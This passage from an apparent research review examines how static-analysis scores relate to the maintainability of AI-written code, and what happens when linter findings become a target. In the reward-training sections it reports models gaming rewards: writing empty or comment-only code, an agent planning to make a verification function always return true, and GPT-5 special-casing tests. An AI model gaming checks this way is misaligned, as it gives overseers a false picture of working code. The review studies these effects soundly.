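| GPT 5.4 | Plain | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% | $0.72 |
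| | Against bloat | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% | $0.90 |
| GPT 5.5 | Plain | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | $1.51 |
| | Against bloat | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | $1.68 |

The prompt produced much better static measures for all three models, but every model cost more and none passed more checkpoints. GPT 5.5 cut its erosion by more than half, yet passed 18 checkpoints instead of 29. If the static measures tracked how easy the code was to extend, later checkpoints should have cost less or been correct more often.

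The experiment isn't decisive, because an agent that puts effort into tidiness has less left for the task, and that could cancel out a real benefit from cleaner code. On the tests for new features alone, GPT 5.4 did slightly better with the prompt (25.5% against 23.5%), while the other two models did worse. Problems also have at most eight checkpoints, and the benefits of a clean structure may take longer to appear.

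Orlanski and colleagues also ran the two measures on 473 Python repositories written mainly by people. Erosion averaged 0.34 in these repositories and 0.68 in the agents' programs, while verbosity averaged 0.19 and 0.44. The agents' programs also differ from established repositories in age, size and purpose, which may explain some of the gap. Among the human repositories, projects with more than 10,000 GitHub stars had slightly higher erosion than hobby projects with fewer than 100 (0.37 against 0.33). Developers evidently maintain some very popular software with a third of its complexity in large functions.

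## What the tools have reported about AI-written code

Studies that run static analysers over AI-written code disagree about whether it is better or worse than human code. Several of the main results reverse when one divides the number of findings by the length of the code, and others depend on one or two rules or on whose code the study uses for the human comparison.

### Human and AI versions of the same function

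The largest direct comparison is *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), which collected 787,562 functions in Python, Java and C from about 34,000 open-source repositories. Three AI models each wrote their own version of every function from its description and first line. The models were DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and one from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 for Python and Java, gpt-oss-20B for C), all far weaker than the best models of 2026. The study did not test whether the generated functions work.

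Improta and colleagues ran pylint on the Python code, PMD on the Java and Clang-Tidy on the C. They turned off the rules on style, naming and documentation, so missing docstrings and stray spaces cannot affect the results. This left 350 rules in pylint.

Here are the results for Python. The last three columns follow from the study's totals and average function lengths.

| Author | Lines per function | Findings per function | Findings per 100 lines | Findings per 100 lines without `protected-access` |
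|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.8 | 1.50 | 11.8 | 6.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.8 | 0.65 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 5.7 | 1.12 | 19.8 | 19 to 20 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7.2 | 2.02 | 27.9 | 22.7 |

With all 350 rules enabled, GPT-3.5 scores better than the human programmers on both measures. But one rule, `protected-access`, accounts for 47% of the findings in the human code. It fires when code outside a class uses one of the class's internal attributes, which Python programmers mark with a leading underscore. Improta and colleagues point out that programmers often use these attributes from outside the class deliberately.

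The count may also be inflated if pylint analysed methods without their classes. Pylint accepts a method's use of its own object's internal attributes only when the method is inside a class. Improta and colleagues wrapped each Java function in a dummy class before analysing it, but describe no such step for Python. If they analysed Python methods on their own, pylint would have flagged ordinary lines such as `return self._name`.

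Without this rule, human code has the fewest findings per line, although GPT-3.5 still has fewer per function (0.62 against 0.80). In Java, with no rule removed, Qwen2.5-Coder and GPT-3.5 also have fewer findings per function than people do (0.56 and 0.73 against 0.91) but more per 100 lines (8.1 each against 6.5). In C, human code has 3.0 findings per 100 lines and the models' code has 4.7 to 14.1. These densities are approximate, and the models' true densities would be somewhat lower because some answers contain more than one function.

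For contest problems, findings per program seemed the fairer measure, because the models had solved the same tasks with programs of different lengths. Here the AI versions are about half as long, which Improta and colleagues attribute to missing error handling, edge cases and input checks. A function without these checks has fewer lines for a linter to flag, so findings per line is the better measure.

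The types of finding also differ between AI-written and human-written code. The most common finding in all three models' Python code is an argument that the function never uses. Pylint reports 213,000 of these for Qwen2.5-Coder, 37% of that model's total, and 27,000 for the human-written code. Part of the gap probably comes from the experiment, which required the models to accept every argument in the original function's first line, even if the description didn't explain what it was for. In human-written Java code, the most common findings concern complex control flow.

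The AI code also has a better Maintainability Index in every language (68.5 against 60.6 in Python). Improta and colleagues warn against reading this as better engineering, since short functions automatically score higher on the index. Length also explains much of the correlation between cyclomatic complexity and the number of findings, which fell from 0.49 to 0.13 in the human Java code after they adjusted for length.

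They then tested a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026. They gave it 600 tasks on which at least two of the older models had produced three or more findings. Its code had 933 findings in total, and the human originals had 947. Its functions were nearly as long as the originals in Python and Java, and about four fifths as long in C. Per line, its code had roughly 15% fewer findings than the human code in Python and a little over 20% more in Java and C. Semgrep, a security scanner, reported problems in 30.2% of the model's answers and 22.7% of the originals.

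### AI-written changes in real projects

Functions written from a short description are a poor guide to code that programmers have reviewed and accepted. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) studied 3.52 million changes that Google's programmers submitted between April 2025 and April 2026. Google records which characters a person typed and which an AI produced, so the researchers did not have to guess who wrote what. By the end of the period, AI had written nearly 70% of the submitted code of known origin.

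Tran and colleagues compared findings per 1,000 lines across 10.46 million lines of C++. AI-written code had more problems with interfaces and with code that was too interdependent. It also made more unnecessary copies of data and more often used hand-written loops where a standard library function would have been faster. These are mostly design and efficiency faults, so excluding layout rules would make little difference. The rates already account for code length.

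Beyond the analyser's results, the study found that AI-written code took more effort to review and used 5–8% more computing resources. The comparison is closer than most because the human code came from the same codebase and went through the same review. But programmers chose which work to give to AI, and although the study compared changes of similar size from the same month and part of the company, the tasks may still have differed.

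Authorship is harder to establish in public projects. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, used only commits whose records name an AI assistant, such as Copilot, Claude or Cursor, which gave them 302,600 commits from 6,299 GitHub repositories. They ran pylint on Python files, ESLint on JavaScript and TypeScript files, and Semgrep on all of them, before and after each commit. They attributed a finding to the AI only if it was new and on a line the commit had changed.

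The tools reported 484,366 findings, of which 89.3% were code smells. Between 7.5% and 14.8% of each assistant's commits introduced at least one finding. The average over all commits was 1.6 findings, so the commits that introduced any must have averaged about eleven or more. A small number of large commits may therefore account for most of the total, which is not adjusted for how much code the assistants wrote.

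Most of the reported issues are code smells. The other 52,000 or so are likely bugs and security problems, roughly one for every six commits. Some are serious. In librealsense, an Intel project, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined. The script crashed, and a maintainer didn't fix it until three weeks later.

Liu and colleagues reported that 22.7% of the findings they could track were still in the latest version of the project. They tracked each finding by looking for the same rule with similar code around it, so a problem that was still there could count as gone if the surrounding lines had been rewritten. The study followed only AI-authored commits, so it does not show whether findings in human code disappear faster.

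Most AI-written changes to build files, the scripts that compile and package software, also introduce no new smells. According to *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026), 824 of the 945 build files that agents changed had no smells before or after the change. New smells appeared in 66, and 31 improved.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

The earlier evidence on Cursor, an AI code editor, comes from *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), which matched the 806 projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. Its difference-in-differences design compares the change in one group with the change in the other over the same months. For example, if findings rose by 50% among adopters and by 15% among the others, the estimated effect of Cursor would be an increase of about 30%, since 1.50/1.15 is about 1.30.

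He and colleagues ran SonarQube on monthly versions of every project from January 2024 to August 2025. Warnings, which include all of SonarQube's findings, rose 30%, and total cognitive complexity rose about 42%. The share of duplicated lines did not change significantly. The initial increase in added code lasted two months.

These are totals for whole codebases, and Cursor made the codebases grow. A second statistical model, which tracked the effects of codebase size over time, found almost no separate effect of Cursor on findings (about −1%, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points), but complexity was still about 9% higher. He and colleagues conclude that the adopters had more findings largely because they had more code, and that projects using Cursor may not have more problems than other projects growing at the same speed.

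That is a reasonable reading, but adjusting for size cannot be the only reason the two results differ, because the paper also lists lines of code among the controls in the first model, where the 30% increase remained. The extra complexity is better supported because it appears in both.

Few of SonarQube's default rules concern layout, so leaving out style rules would probably change the 30% less than it would change a pylint count. The paper combines reliability, maintainability and security findings in one total, so readers can't tell whether likely bugs increased. In the second model, increases in findings and complexity were also followed by fewer lines added the next month, which is some evidence that findings predict slower work.

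### Sonar's study and the "no direct correlation" claim

Sonar tested models on separate Java tasks, with no human code for comparison. Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025), in *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, had five models solve 4,442 tasks and ran SonarQube's default Java profile, about 550 rules, on the answers. Here are the results, with lines and findings per task calculated from the published totals:

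| Model | Tests passed | Lines per task | Findings per task | Findings per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.0% | 83 | 1.63 | 19.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5% | 65 | 1.48 | 22.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.7% | 47 | 1.23 | 26.1 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 61.5% | 44 | 1.16 | 26.2 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 60.4% | 27 | 0.88 | 32.4 |

Among the five models in Sabra and colleagues' table, those that pass more tests have more findings per task and fewer per 1,000 lines, without exception. These are perfect rank correlations in opposite directions, although the paper reports "no direct correlation" between a model's pass rate and the number of findings in its passing answers. Five models are too few to establish a general rule.

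The claim is based on a measure called issues per passing task, which also counts findings in failed answers. Dividing all 7,225 findings for Claude Sonnet 4 by 77.04% of the 4,442 tasks gives its value of 2.11, and the same calculation gives the other four values. The pass rates come from only two of the three sets of tasks, the Java versions of HumanEval and MBPP, while the findings come from all three.

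For every model, 90–93% of the findings were code smells, 5–8% were bugs and about 2% were security vulnerabilities. Naming, style and documentation made up less than 3% of the smells, so the results would hold without them. Dead, unused or redundant code accounted for 43% of OpenCoder-8B's smells and 15% of Claude Sonnet 4's. This code included hundreds of empty classes, some of which may be placeholders that a model wrote so that its answer would compile. That would be sensible in an exercise but odd in a real project.

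Sonar has also used these data to argue that a newer model can pass more tests but write worse bugs. The share of bugs at the highest severity rose from 7% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code to 14% in Claude Sonnet 4's, and the number of these bugs per 1,000 lines rose from about 0.09 to 0.16. But 54 of the newer model's 58 bugs at that level break the same rule, which requires a program to close the files and connections it opens. This is a real weakness that a team could look for directly.

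### GPT-4o against contest programmers

*Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about AI. It used APPS, a collection of 10,000 Python problems with human solutions from contest and practice sites such as Codeforces. GPT-4o answered in three ways: from the question alone (zero-shot), with human solutions to the same question in the prompt (few-shot), and after extra training on 240 questions (fine-tuned). SonarQube then checked the human solutions and the three sets of GPT-4o code with its default Python rules.

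Santa Molison and colleagues conclude that the model's code has fewer bugs than human code and mostly takes less effort to fix. Their results for code smells were more mixed. On introductory problems, the odds of a smell were 3.57 times as high in the model's zero-shot code as in human code. The odds ratio was 1.3 on interview problems and 0.67 on competition problems, and neither of those differences was statistically significant.

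The percentages behind these odds add up to 100 across the four sets of code, so the odds are based on each set's share of all the smells at that level of difficulty, not on how often a program has a smell. On introductory problems, zero-shot code has 51% of the smells and human code has 22%. Those shares give an odds ratio of about 3.6, close to the published one, but zero-shot code has only 2.3 times as many smells, and that figure is not adjusted for the number or length of the programs.

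The paper's praise for fine-tuning has the same weakness. The fine-tuned model answered only 160 questions at each level. If the other sets covered more of the collection, as the paper's description suggests, the fine-tuned code would account for a smaller share of the findings regardless of its quality.

The result for bugs is also hard to interpret because SonarQube counted more bugs in the human code than in the zero-shot code, yet the human code passed its tests more often. On introductory problems, the published shares are consistent with about 57 bugs in the human code and 5 in the zero-shot code. All but one of the 57 have the highest severity, which suggests that one or two rules account for nearly all of them. In a sample of 15 problems, every human solution passed its tests, compared with 8 of the zero-shot answers and 13 of the few-shot ones.

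Kadam cites an older study in which Liu and others ran static analysers on 4,066 ChatGPT solutions to Java and Python tasks and found style or maintainability problems in 1,930 (47%). This is the share of programs that were not clean, so it depends on the rules and on program length just as heavily as the clean share does, and leaving out style rules would lower it. The figure is a useful record of early concern about ChatGPT's code, but it is weak evidence about models released since.

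### Testing the explanations

Here is how the comparisons with human code look before and after adjusting for length:

| Study | AI code | Human code | Total findings | Findings per line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improta and colleagues | Functions by GPT-3.5 | The open-source originals | Fewer in AI code | More in AI code, in Python only after dropping one rule |
| Improta and colleagues | Functions by Claude Opus 4.8 | The open-source originals | About equal | Fewer in Python, more in Java and C |
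| Tran and colleagues | C++ at Google | Same codebase | Not the measure used | More in AI code in several categories |
| He and colleagues | Projects using Cursor | Similar projects without Cursor | 30% more with Cursor | About equal in the model that tracks size |
| Santa Molison and colleagues | Contest answers by GPT-4o | Contest solutions | Fewer bugs, more smells on easy problems | Not reported |

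Length explains part of the conflict. Adjusting for it turns GPT-3.5's apparent advantage into a disadvantage and removes most of Cursor's apparent disadvantage.

Programmers in a contest write for speed and throw the code away afterwards, so AI-written code can easily look good by comparison. One human solution that Santa Molison and colleagues reproduce imports everything from a library and uses none of it. Compared with such code, GPT-4o's smells became relatively less common as the problems got harder. Kadam cites a study by Paul and others that used professionally written Java solutions instead. Code from all four AI models had more smells than the professionals' code, and the gap grew with the difficulty of the task. The two studies also differ in language and model, so they only suggest that the choice of human code affects the result.

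The choice of comparison code may also explain why studies disagree about the complexity of AI code. Kadam cites another study that found AI code to be shorter but more complex than benchmark reference solutions. Improta and colleagues found it shorter and simpler than open-source functions. Benchmark authors write tidy solutions to small problems, while open-source functions gain checks and special cases over the years.

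**Exercises and whole repositories.** AI code has looked better in exercises than in real projects on measures of complexity. The AI functions that Improta and colleagues studied had about 60% as many branches as the originals, while projects that adopted Cursor became more complex even after adjusting for size. A one-line description gives a model little reason to handle unusual cases, whereas an assistant in a real project has to fit its code around the existing code. The pattern is less clear for findings, since Google's data show more problems per line in several categories and the Cursor data show no clear excess.

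Much of the worst evidence comes from older models. Python code from DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder had several times as many findings per line as human code, whereas code from Claude Opus 4.8 was close to the human level on the tasks that Improta and colleagues gave it. Opus 4.8's code still had more frequent security findings than human code, however. In Kadam's maintainability tests of thirteen current models, more capable models did better, and in Sonar's data, the density of findings fell as pass rates rose. Huang and colleagues found on LiveCodeBench that stronger models tend to write longer answers to hard problems, so the number of findings per program can rise even as models improve.

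The `protected-access` rule has a large enough effect to decide whether people or GPT-3.5 rank first. One or two rules may also explain the headline result about bugs in the contest solutions. The choice of tool can change the result too. Afrin and colleagues found that the same prompts made code look worse in pylint and flake8 but mostly better in SonarCloud. All of these differences could appear even if the code were equally easy to maintain.

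Sonar sells the tool it used, and its paper concludes that AI-written code needs static analysis before release. Kadam classes Sonar's data as grey literature and does not use it as evidence for or against any technique. Sonar's commercial interest seems to have affected its choice of question more than its numbers. The paper reports findings in every model's code but has no human code for comparison, so a buyer cannot tell whether a human team would need the product just as much. Google reported faults in AI-written code although it sells AI models. The problems with the odds ratios arose in independent academic work.

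### How much of the literature rests on static measures

These studies are a fair sample of the field. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, the review mentioned earlier, covers 24 empirical studies and finds both improvements and risks in AI-written code, with no standard way to evaluate it. Most of the 24 studies measure maintainability by proxy, so agreement among them would not be independent evidence that AI-written code is hard to maintain, because studies that use the same kind of proxy can share its errors.

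Comparisons with human code are less common than the public debate suggests. Of the 12 studies that Improta and colleagues list as closest to their own, only four compare AI code directly with human code. Kadam writes that studies of AI code use such different instruments that readers cannot compare their numbers.

Only two studies in this section tracked a project's work after AI code was added. Tran and colleagues recorded review effort and computing costs at Google, and He and colleagues recorded how much code each project went on to add. Neither team timed programmers as they changed AI-written code.

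## What happens when the analyser's verdict becomes the target

Inferring easy maintenance from few findings assumes that a number keeps its meaning once someone optimises it. The usual reason to doubt this is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control, and people now shorten this to the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, among programmers who never think about pylint's docstring rule, those who write docstrings may also design their code carefully, so docstrings are weak evidence of good design. A model rewarded for docstrings will write them, but its designs may not improve. The damage depends on how strongly the process optimises the score. Choosing among existing programs by score is weak optimisation, because nobody wrote them to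 score well. Asking a model to revise a program until the findings disappear is stronger, and training a model on the score can be the strongest.

### Choosing training data by pylint score

Language models learn to program from large collections of public code, much of it poor, so the people who assemble these collections filter them. Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, built a Python collection called SwallowCode this way. They started with about 41 million files from a public dataset, dropped those that did not compile, ran pylint on the remaining 36.7 million and kept the 24.1 million that scored at least 7.0.

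The default score would not have worked as a filter, so they changed it in two ways. They turned off nine rules, covering import errors, missing file descriptions, missing function docstrings, names, line length, import order, import grouping, classes with few public methods, and leftover to-do notes. They say they did this because some findings depend on the computer that runs pylint. That is a good reason to turn off the import error rule, since pylint would have marked files down for using libraries missing from that computer. It does not explain turning off the rules on docstrings, names or line length, but the scoring formula suggests another reason. A five-statement file with one function and no docstrings has two convention findings and scores 6.0, so a threshold of 7.0 would have removed many short files just for lacking documentation.

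The second change was a penalty for comments:

```
adjusted score = pylint score * (1 - comment tokens / all tokens)
```

Some files in the collection were mostly comments, with hardly any code. Pylint does not count comments as statements, so a file with 40 lines of commented text and one `print("done")` scores 10.00 once the docstring rule is off. The comment penalty lowers this to about 5.3. Ordinary commented code still passes, because a comment counts as one token however long it is. For example, a file made up entirely of lines like `x = 1`, each with a comment above it, would drop from 10.00 to about 8.3, still above the threshold.

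To test each step, Fujii and colleagues continued training Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on about 50 billion tokens, 8 billion of them code. Only the code differed between runs.

| Code in the training data | HumanEval pass rate | HumanEval+ pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 36.89% | 31.40% |
| Files that compile | 37.87% | 31.10% |
| Files that also score at least 7.0 in pylint | 39.45% | 33.17% |
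| The same files, rewritten by a larger model for style | 48.60% | 41.10% |
| Rewritten again to be self-contained and efficient | 53.96% | 48.05% |

The pylint step added 1.58 points on HumanEval, which is fewer than three of its 164 problems. That gain is small next to those from the rewriting steps, and it may be partly noise, since each dataset had only one training run and the score moved by a similar amount between checkpoints of the same run. After the first 10 billion tokens, the model trained on pylint-filtered code was slightly behind.

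These results concern correctness. Fujii and colleagues did not measure whether the trained models wrote code that was easier to maintain. Kadam notes that researchers often enforce quality on the training data and then measure only the correctness of the model's code.

The rewriting for style also cut scores on MBPP, the other collection of short Python problems, by about 10 points. MBPP's tests call functions by names such as `is_Power_Of_Two`, but a model trained on tidied code tended to write the name in lower case, as Python's style guide recommends, so the tests could not find the function. Fujii and colleagues reasonably concluded that MBPP was a poor test of their models and dropped it. But the same habit would break a real project whose existing code calls the function by its original name.

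### Feeding findings back to the model

An analyser loop feeds a tool's findings back to the model and prompts it to revise the code. Blyth and colleagues tested one with GPT-4o on 470 Python tasks, most of which come with tests. In each round, the procedure ran Bandit and pylint, inserted descriptions of some of the findings at the relevant lines, and prompted the model for a corrected program. It kept the new version only if a fitness score did not fall, and ran for at most ten rounds. The score subtracts 10 to 30 points for each security finding and 3 for each pylint finding of any category, and a program that fails a test gets minus infinity.

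Here are the results when the procedure showed the model up to five findings a round:

| Share of programs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With a Bandit security finding | 44.64% | 14.89% |
| With a pylint convention finding | 85.78% | 11.38% |
| With a pylint warning | 57.11% | 13.13% |
| With a pylint refactoring finding | 13.13% | 1.31% |
| With a pylint error | 20.57% | 13.57% |
| That pass their tests | 37.20% | 47.48% |

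Some of these repairs are plainly worthwhile. GPT-4o fixed every finding about a web request without a time limit, a fault that can make a program hang forever. It also removed 83% to 89% of the findings about missing docstrings, depending on the kind, but these are easy to fix, and nobody checked whether the new docstrings were useful.

The table is biased because the tools that measured the improvement also supplied the feedback. The rise in the pass rate is better evidence, since the tests are independent of the analysers. But when a program failed, the model also received the error details from the tests, so the extra correct programs may be due more to the test results than to pylint or Bandit.

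The test gate was also weaker than it looks, because when both the old and the new version fail their tests, the procedure keeps the one with fewer weighted findings. About 63% of the programs failed at the start and 53% still failed at the end, so for roughly half of them there was never a passing version to keep.

In one example from the paper, Bandit flagged a function that counts the rows of a database table because it pasted the table's name into the query. GPT-4o replaced the name with a question mark and supplied the name separately, which is the standard defence when the inserted text is a value. Databases do not accept such a placeholder for a table's name, so SQLite would reject the query, and the function would print an error message and return nothing. Bandit's finding disappears, and Blyth and colleagues count it as resolved. Any test that counts the rows of a real table would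 expose the fault, but the gate would reject the change only if the earlier version had passed that test.

Three kinds of finding became more common over the rounds. One was pylint's message for functions with too many branches, a structural problem that seems more likely to matter to maintainers than a missing docstring. Another was the fatal message pylint prints when it crashes on a file. The fitness score lists no weight for fatal findings, so a program that crashes pylint could look cleaner than one that pylint can read.

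People sometimes reject fixes that the analyser accepts. Kadam cites a user study of CORE, a loop that uses the security analyser CodeQL, in which reviewers rejected 55.11% of the revisions that CodeQL accepted. He also cites an experiment in which adding a static analyser as a gate on repeated revisions raised the rate of hidden damage from 12.5% to 20.8%, because the analyser's rules did not detect the model's deletion of defensive checks.

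### Findings as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many programs, and training adjusts it to make the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is usually whether the program passes its tests. Running tests is slow, and an almost correct program can get the same zero as nonsense. Static checks are faster and give partial credit.

*A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards, including one from static checking and one from running tests, on four small code models. The table gives pass rates as fractions.

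| Model | HumanEval: before | Static checks | Tests | MBPP: before | Static checks | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.884 | 0.854 | 0.915 | 0.825 | 0.862 | 0.852 |
| Seed-Coder | 0.848 | 0.854 | 0.848 | 0.852 | 0.868 | 0.862 |
| DiffuCoder | 0.652 | 0.677 | 0.591 | 0.701 | 0.725 | 0.720 |
| Dream-Coder | 0.701 | 0.738 | 0.683 | 0.765 | 0.786 | 0.780 |

The static reward beat the test reward everywhere except on HumanEval with Qwen2.5-Coder, where it left the model worse than before training. It also roughly halved the training time for the first two models in the table. Most of the changes are small. On HumanEval, Dream-Coder solved about six more problems and Qwen2.5-Coder about five fewer, though Qwen2.5-Coder improved on MBPP.

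This result is useful for learning how to cheaply train models to write correct code. It provides little evidence about maintainability, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge, because they measured only pass rates. The rewards might rank differently on readability.

The effect on the code itself is clearer in REAL, a training method that rewards a model for passing tests and for satisfying a security analyser and a type checker. Kadam reports that when REAL's developers first rewarded quality alone, the model learned to write empty code or comments. The formulas in the earlier sections make it easy to see why.

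An empty file has no findings, so flake8's total is 0 and SonarQube's technical debt is 0 minutes. The Maintainability Index falls with length, so the one-line program `x = 1` gets about 95 out of 100. Kadam cites a case in which effectively empty output scored 100 on the index and had no code smells. Pylint is a partial exception, because it gives no score to a file without statements. But a model needs only two statements to get full marks:

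```python
"""Select numbers from a list."""

def evens(values):
    """Return the even numbers in values."""
    return values
```

This function returns its input unchanged, but it scores 10.00 in pylint and has no flake8 findings. The working version that a model first wrote for this task scored 4.29 from pylint.

Shorter programs tend to have fewer findings, so a reward based on the number of findings pushes the model towards writing stubs. If each statement independently has a 5% chance of a finding, a 40-statement solution has about a 13% chance of having no findings, while a two-statement stub has a 90% chance.

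Pylint divides by the number of statements, which removes the pressure to write shorter code, but a model can then raise its score by padding the program with harmless statements. A model could also learn to write suppression comments. Ruff's speed would make it convenient as a reward, but it reports findings much as flake8 does, so a reward that subtracts them would favour shorter code, as with any other count.

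Adding tests to the reward helps, but it matters how the test result is combined with the quality score. Suppose a model solves a hard kind of problem 10% of the time, and its honest attempts get a quality score of 0.8 out of 1, while a stub gets 1.0. If the reward is the sum of the quality score and the test result (0 or 1), honest attempts average 0.9 and stubs get 1.0, so training still favours the stub. If the reward is the product of the two, honest attempts average 0.08 and stubs get 0.

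Models can also game tests. Kadam cites a training run in which an agent planned to make a verification function always return true. He also cites a benchmark built to detect special-casing of tests, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks. A program that looks up the expected answers passes its tests and can have no analyser findings, but it is useless to anyone who has to extend it.

### Ten techniques at equal cost

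Most studies of analyser loops compare a model that makes several calls with the same model making one. This gives the loop an unfair advantage, because a model that writes four programs and keeps the best will usually beat its own first attempt without any feedback. Best-of-n sampling does this by drawing n programs, discarding those that fail the tests shown in the prompt, and using a ranking rule to pick one of the rest.

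Few of the studies in Kadam's review gave the techniques they compared equal compute, so in October 2026 he ran ten techniques himself with the same number of model calls. They were a quality instruction in the prompt, planning before coding, self-criticism, a second model as reviewer, retrieval of style guides, three kinds of extra training, best-of-n, and an analyser loop modelled on Blyth and colleagues'. The loop showed the model up to three findings a round from pylint, Bandit and Safety (which checks third-party packages), and kept a revision only if it passed the tests in the prompt and reduced the number of findings. Best-of-n ranked its samples by findings from the same tools.

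Kadam then measured the results with SonarQube's findings, cognitive complexity, and a judge, Claude Opus 5.5, that rated readability and maintainability from 1 to 5. He tested correctness on HumanEval+ and on programming contests held after 1 July 2026, whose problems no model could have seen in training. The table covers one call, the best of four calls, and an analyser loop with up to four calls.

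| Model | Method | Maintainability findings per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity per function | Judge score | HumanEval+ | New contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | One call | 21.37 | 7.68 | 4.30 | 96.40% | 69.82% |
| | Best of four | 15.32 | 7.26 | 4.73 | 98.11% | 68.03% |
| | Analyser loop | 7.81 | 7.75 | 4.53 | 90.23% | 72.17% |
| gpt-oss-120b | One call | 29.22 | 10.72 | 3.55 | 81.27% | 21.94% |
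| | Best of four | 21.82 | 10.40 | 3.92 | 84.85% | 25.26% |
| | Analyser loop | 11.31 | 9.79 | 3.75 | 84.86% | 22.71% |
| Gemma 4 31B | One call | 26.52 | 9.83 | 3.74 | 96.06% | 27.68% |
| | Best of four | 19.23 | 8.86 | 4.48 | 94.01% | 29.13% |
| | Analyser loop | 10.19 | 9.01 | 3.94 | 86.12% | 28.48% |
| Gemma 4 26B | One call | 28.89 | 9.69 | 3.96 | 89.16% | 22.99% |
| | Best of four | 20.65 | 9.91 | 4.27 | 86.38% | 24.11% |
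| | Analyser loop | 10.80 | 9.44 | 3.84 | 84.11% | 22.34% |

On every model, the loop left about half as many findings as best-of-four. SonarQube's counts include the reports from pylint and Bandit, so this largely measures whether the model removed the findings it had been shown. The judge still rated the loop's code below best-of-four's on all four models, by 0.17 to 0.54 points. Cognitive complexity was lower on one model, higher on another and about the same on the other two. The judge rated the loop's code higher than code from a single call on three of the four models, so the loop seems to have improved the code, but by less than drawing more samples did.

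This is close to a direct demonstration of Goodhart's law. Kadam rated 440 of the programs by hand, and those with fewer SonarQube maintainability findings generally got higher ratings (correlation −0.81). If that relation had held once the findings became the target, halving them should have clearly raised the ratings. Kadam and a second rater gave the loop's code an average rating 0.14 points below that of the best-of-n code, a difference within the margin of error of about 0.26.

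Best-of-n also uses the findings, so it is under some of the same pressure. It may fare better partly because it can only choose programs the model would have written anyway, while in the loop the model edits code solely to remove a message.

The loop's effect on correctness is less clear. Its HumanEval+ score was up to 9.94 points below that of a single call, although every revision had to pass the tests in the prompt. The new contests showed no such loss. For Gemma 4 31B, the model with the 9.94-point loss, the loop scored 0.80 points above the single call. Kadam offers two explanations that his data cannot separate. The models may have seen HumanEval's problems during training, so that revision disturbs a memorised answer, or a model that already scores 96% may have little room to move except down. The contest results have a margin of error of about six points, so a smaller loss could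 have gone undetected.

The loop may also reduce performance on larger tasks. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks in real repositories, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 66.24% with the loop and 75.17% in a single run, a drop of 8.93 points that exceeds the margin of error. The loop scored below the single run for 11 of the 13 models Kadam tested, and by 2.5 points on average over all 13. Most of these differences are too small to mean much individually, but their direction is fairly consistent.

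The comparison has some weaknesses. Kadam matched the number of calls, not the amount of text, and the loop often stopped early, so it used on average only about 60% of its allowance. Claude Opus 5.5 was both the judge and one of the models under test. However, a second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, also rated the loop's code worse on three of the four models and better on none. The second human rater was a colleague of Kadam's. The quality measures also cover programs that failed their tests, which can look clean even though they don't work.

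Kadam got a more favourable result by training the two Gemma models further, with a reward for passing tests and having no findings. With four samples per task, the trained models had 12.93 and 13.96 findings per 1,000 lines, against 19.23 and 20.65 for best-of-four without the training. The judge rated one model's code about the same and the other's slightly higher. Neither model started writing trivial code, and their results on the new contests hardly changed. However, the 31B model scored 7.72 points lower on HumanEval+ than a single call, and the human raters saw no clear difference from best-of-four.

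He also compared 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B. Only one beat best-of-n on its main target by more than the margin of error, while 22 did clearly worse. With 66 comparisons, about two would be expected to beat it by that much by chance alone. Of the 15 techniques aimed at maintainability, 13 got a higher pylint score than a single call, by at most 1.35 points.

### Asking for quality in the prompt

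The simplest way to try to improve an analyser's verdict is to ask the model for good code. In Kadam's tests with a single call, asking for quality raised SonarQube's count by 3.99 to 7.11 findings per 1,000 lines on all four models. The programs were 9% to 14% longer and had more findings each, so the higher rate was not caused by shorter programs. Cognitive complexity and the judge's ratings barely changed.

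A study that allowed more calls with the instruction than without it could easily reach the opposite conclusion. With the instruction and four samples per task, Claude Opus 5.5 had 20.01 findings per 1,000 lines, compared with 21.37 from one plain call. With four samples and no instruction, it had 15.32. The apparent gain comes from choosing among samples, and the instruction made the result of that choice worse.

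Some prompts do improve the static measures. Kadam cites CodePromptEval, an experiment in which telling the model to act as someone who follows best practices for maintainability reduced pylint's findings and complexity but also slightly reduced correctness. In SlopCodeBench, prompts against bloated code also greatly lowered the scores on the static measures, but they did not make the later work cheaper. Asking for a specific kind of tidiness can evidently produce it, while a general request for quality may just produce more code.

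### How far gates, several signals and independent checks help

People who train models on analyser findings can reasonably respond to this by requiring the code to pass its tests, combining several signals so that no single one dominates, and judging the result with a measure they didn't use in training.

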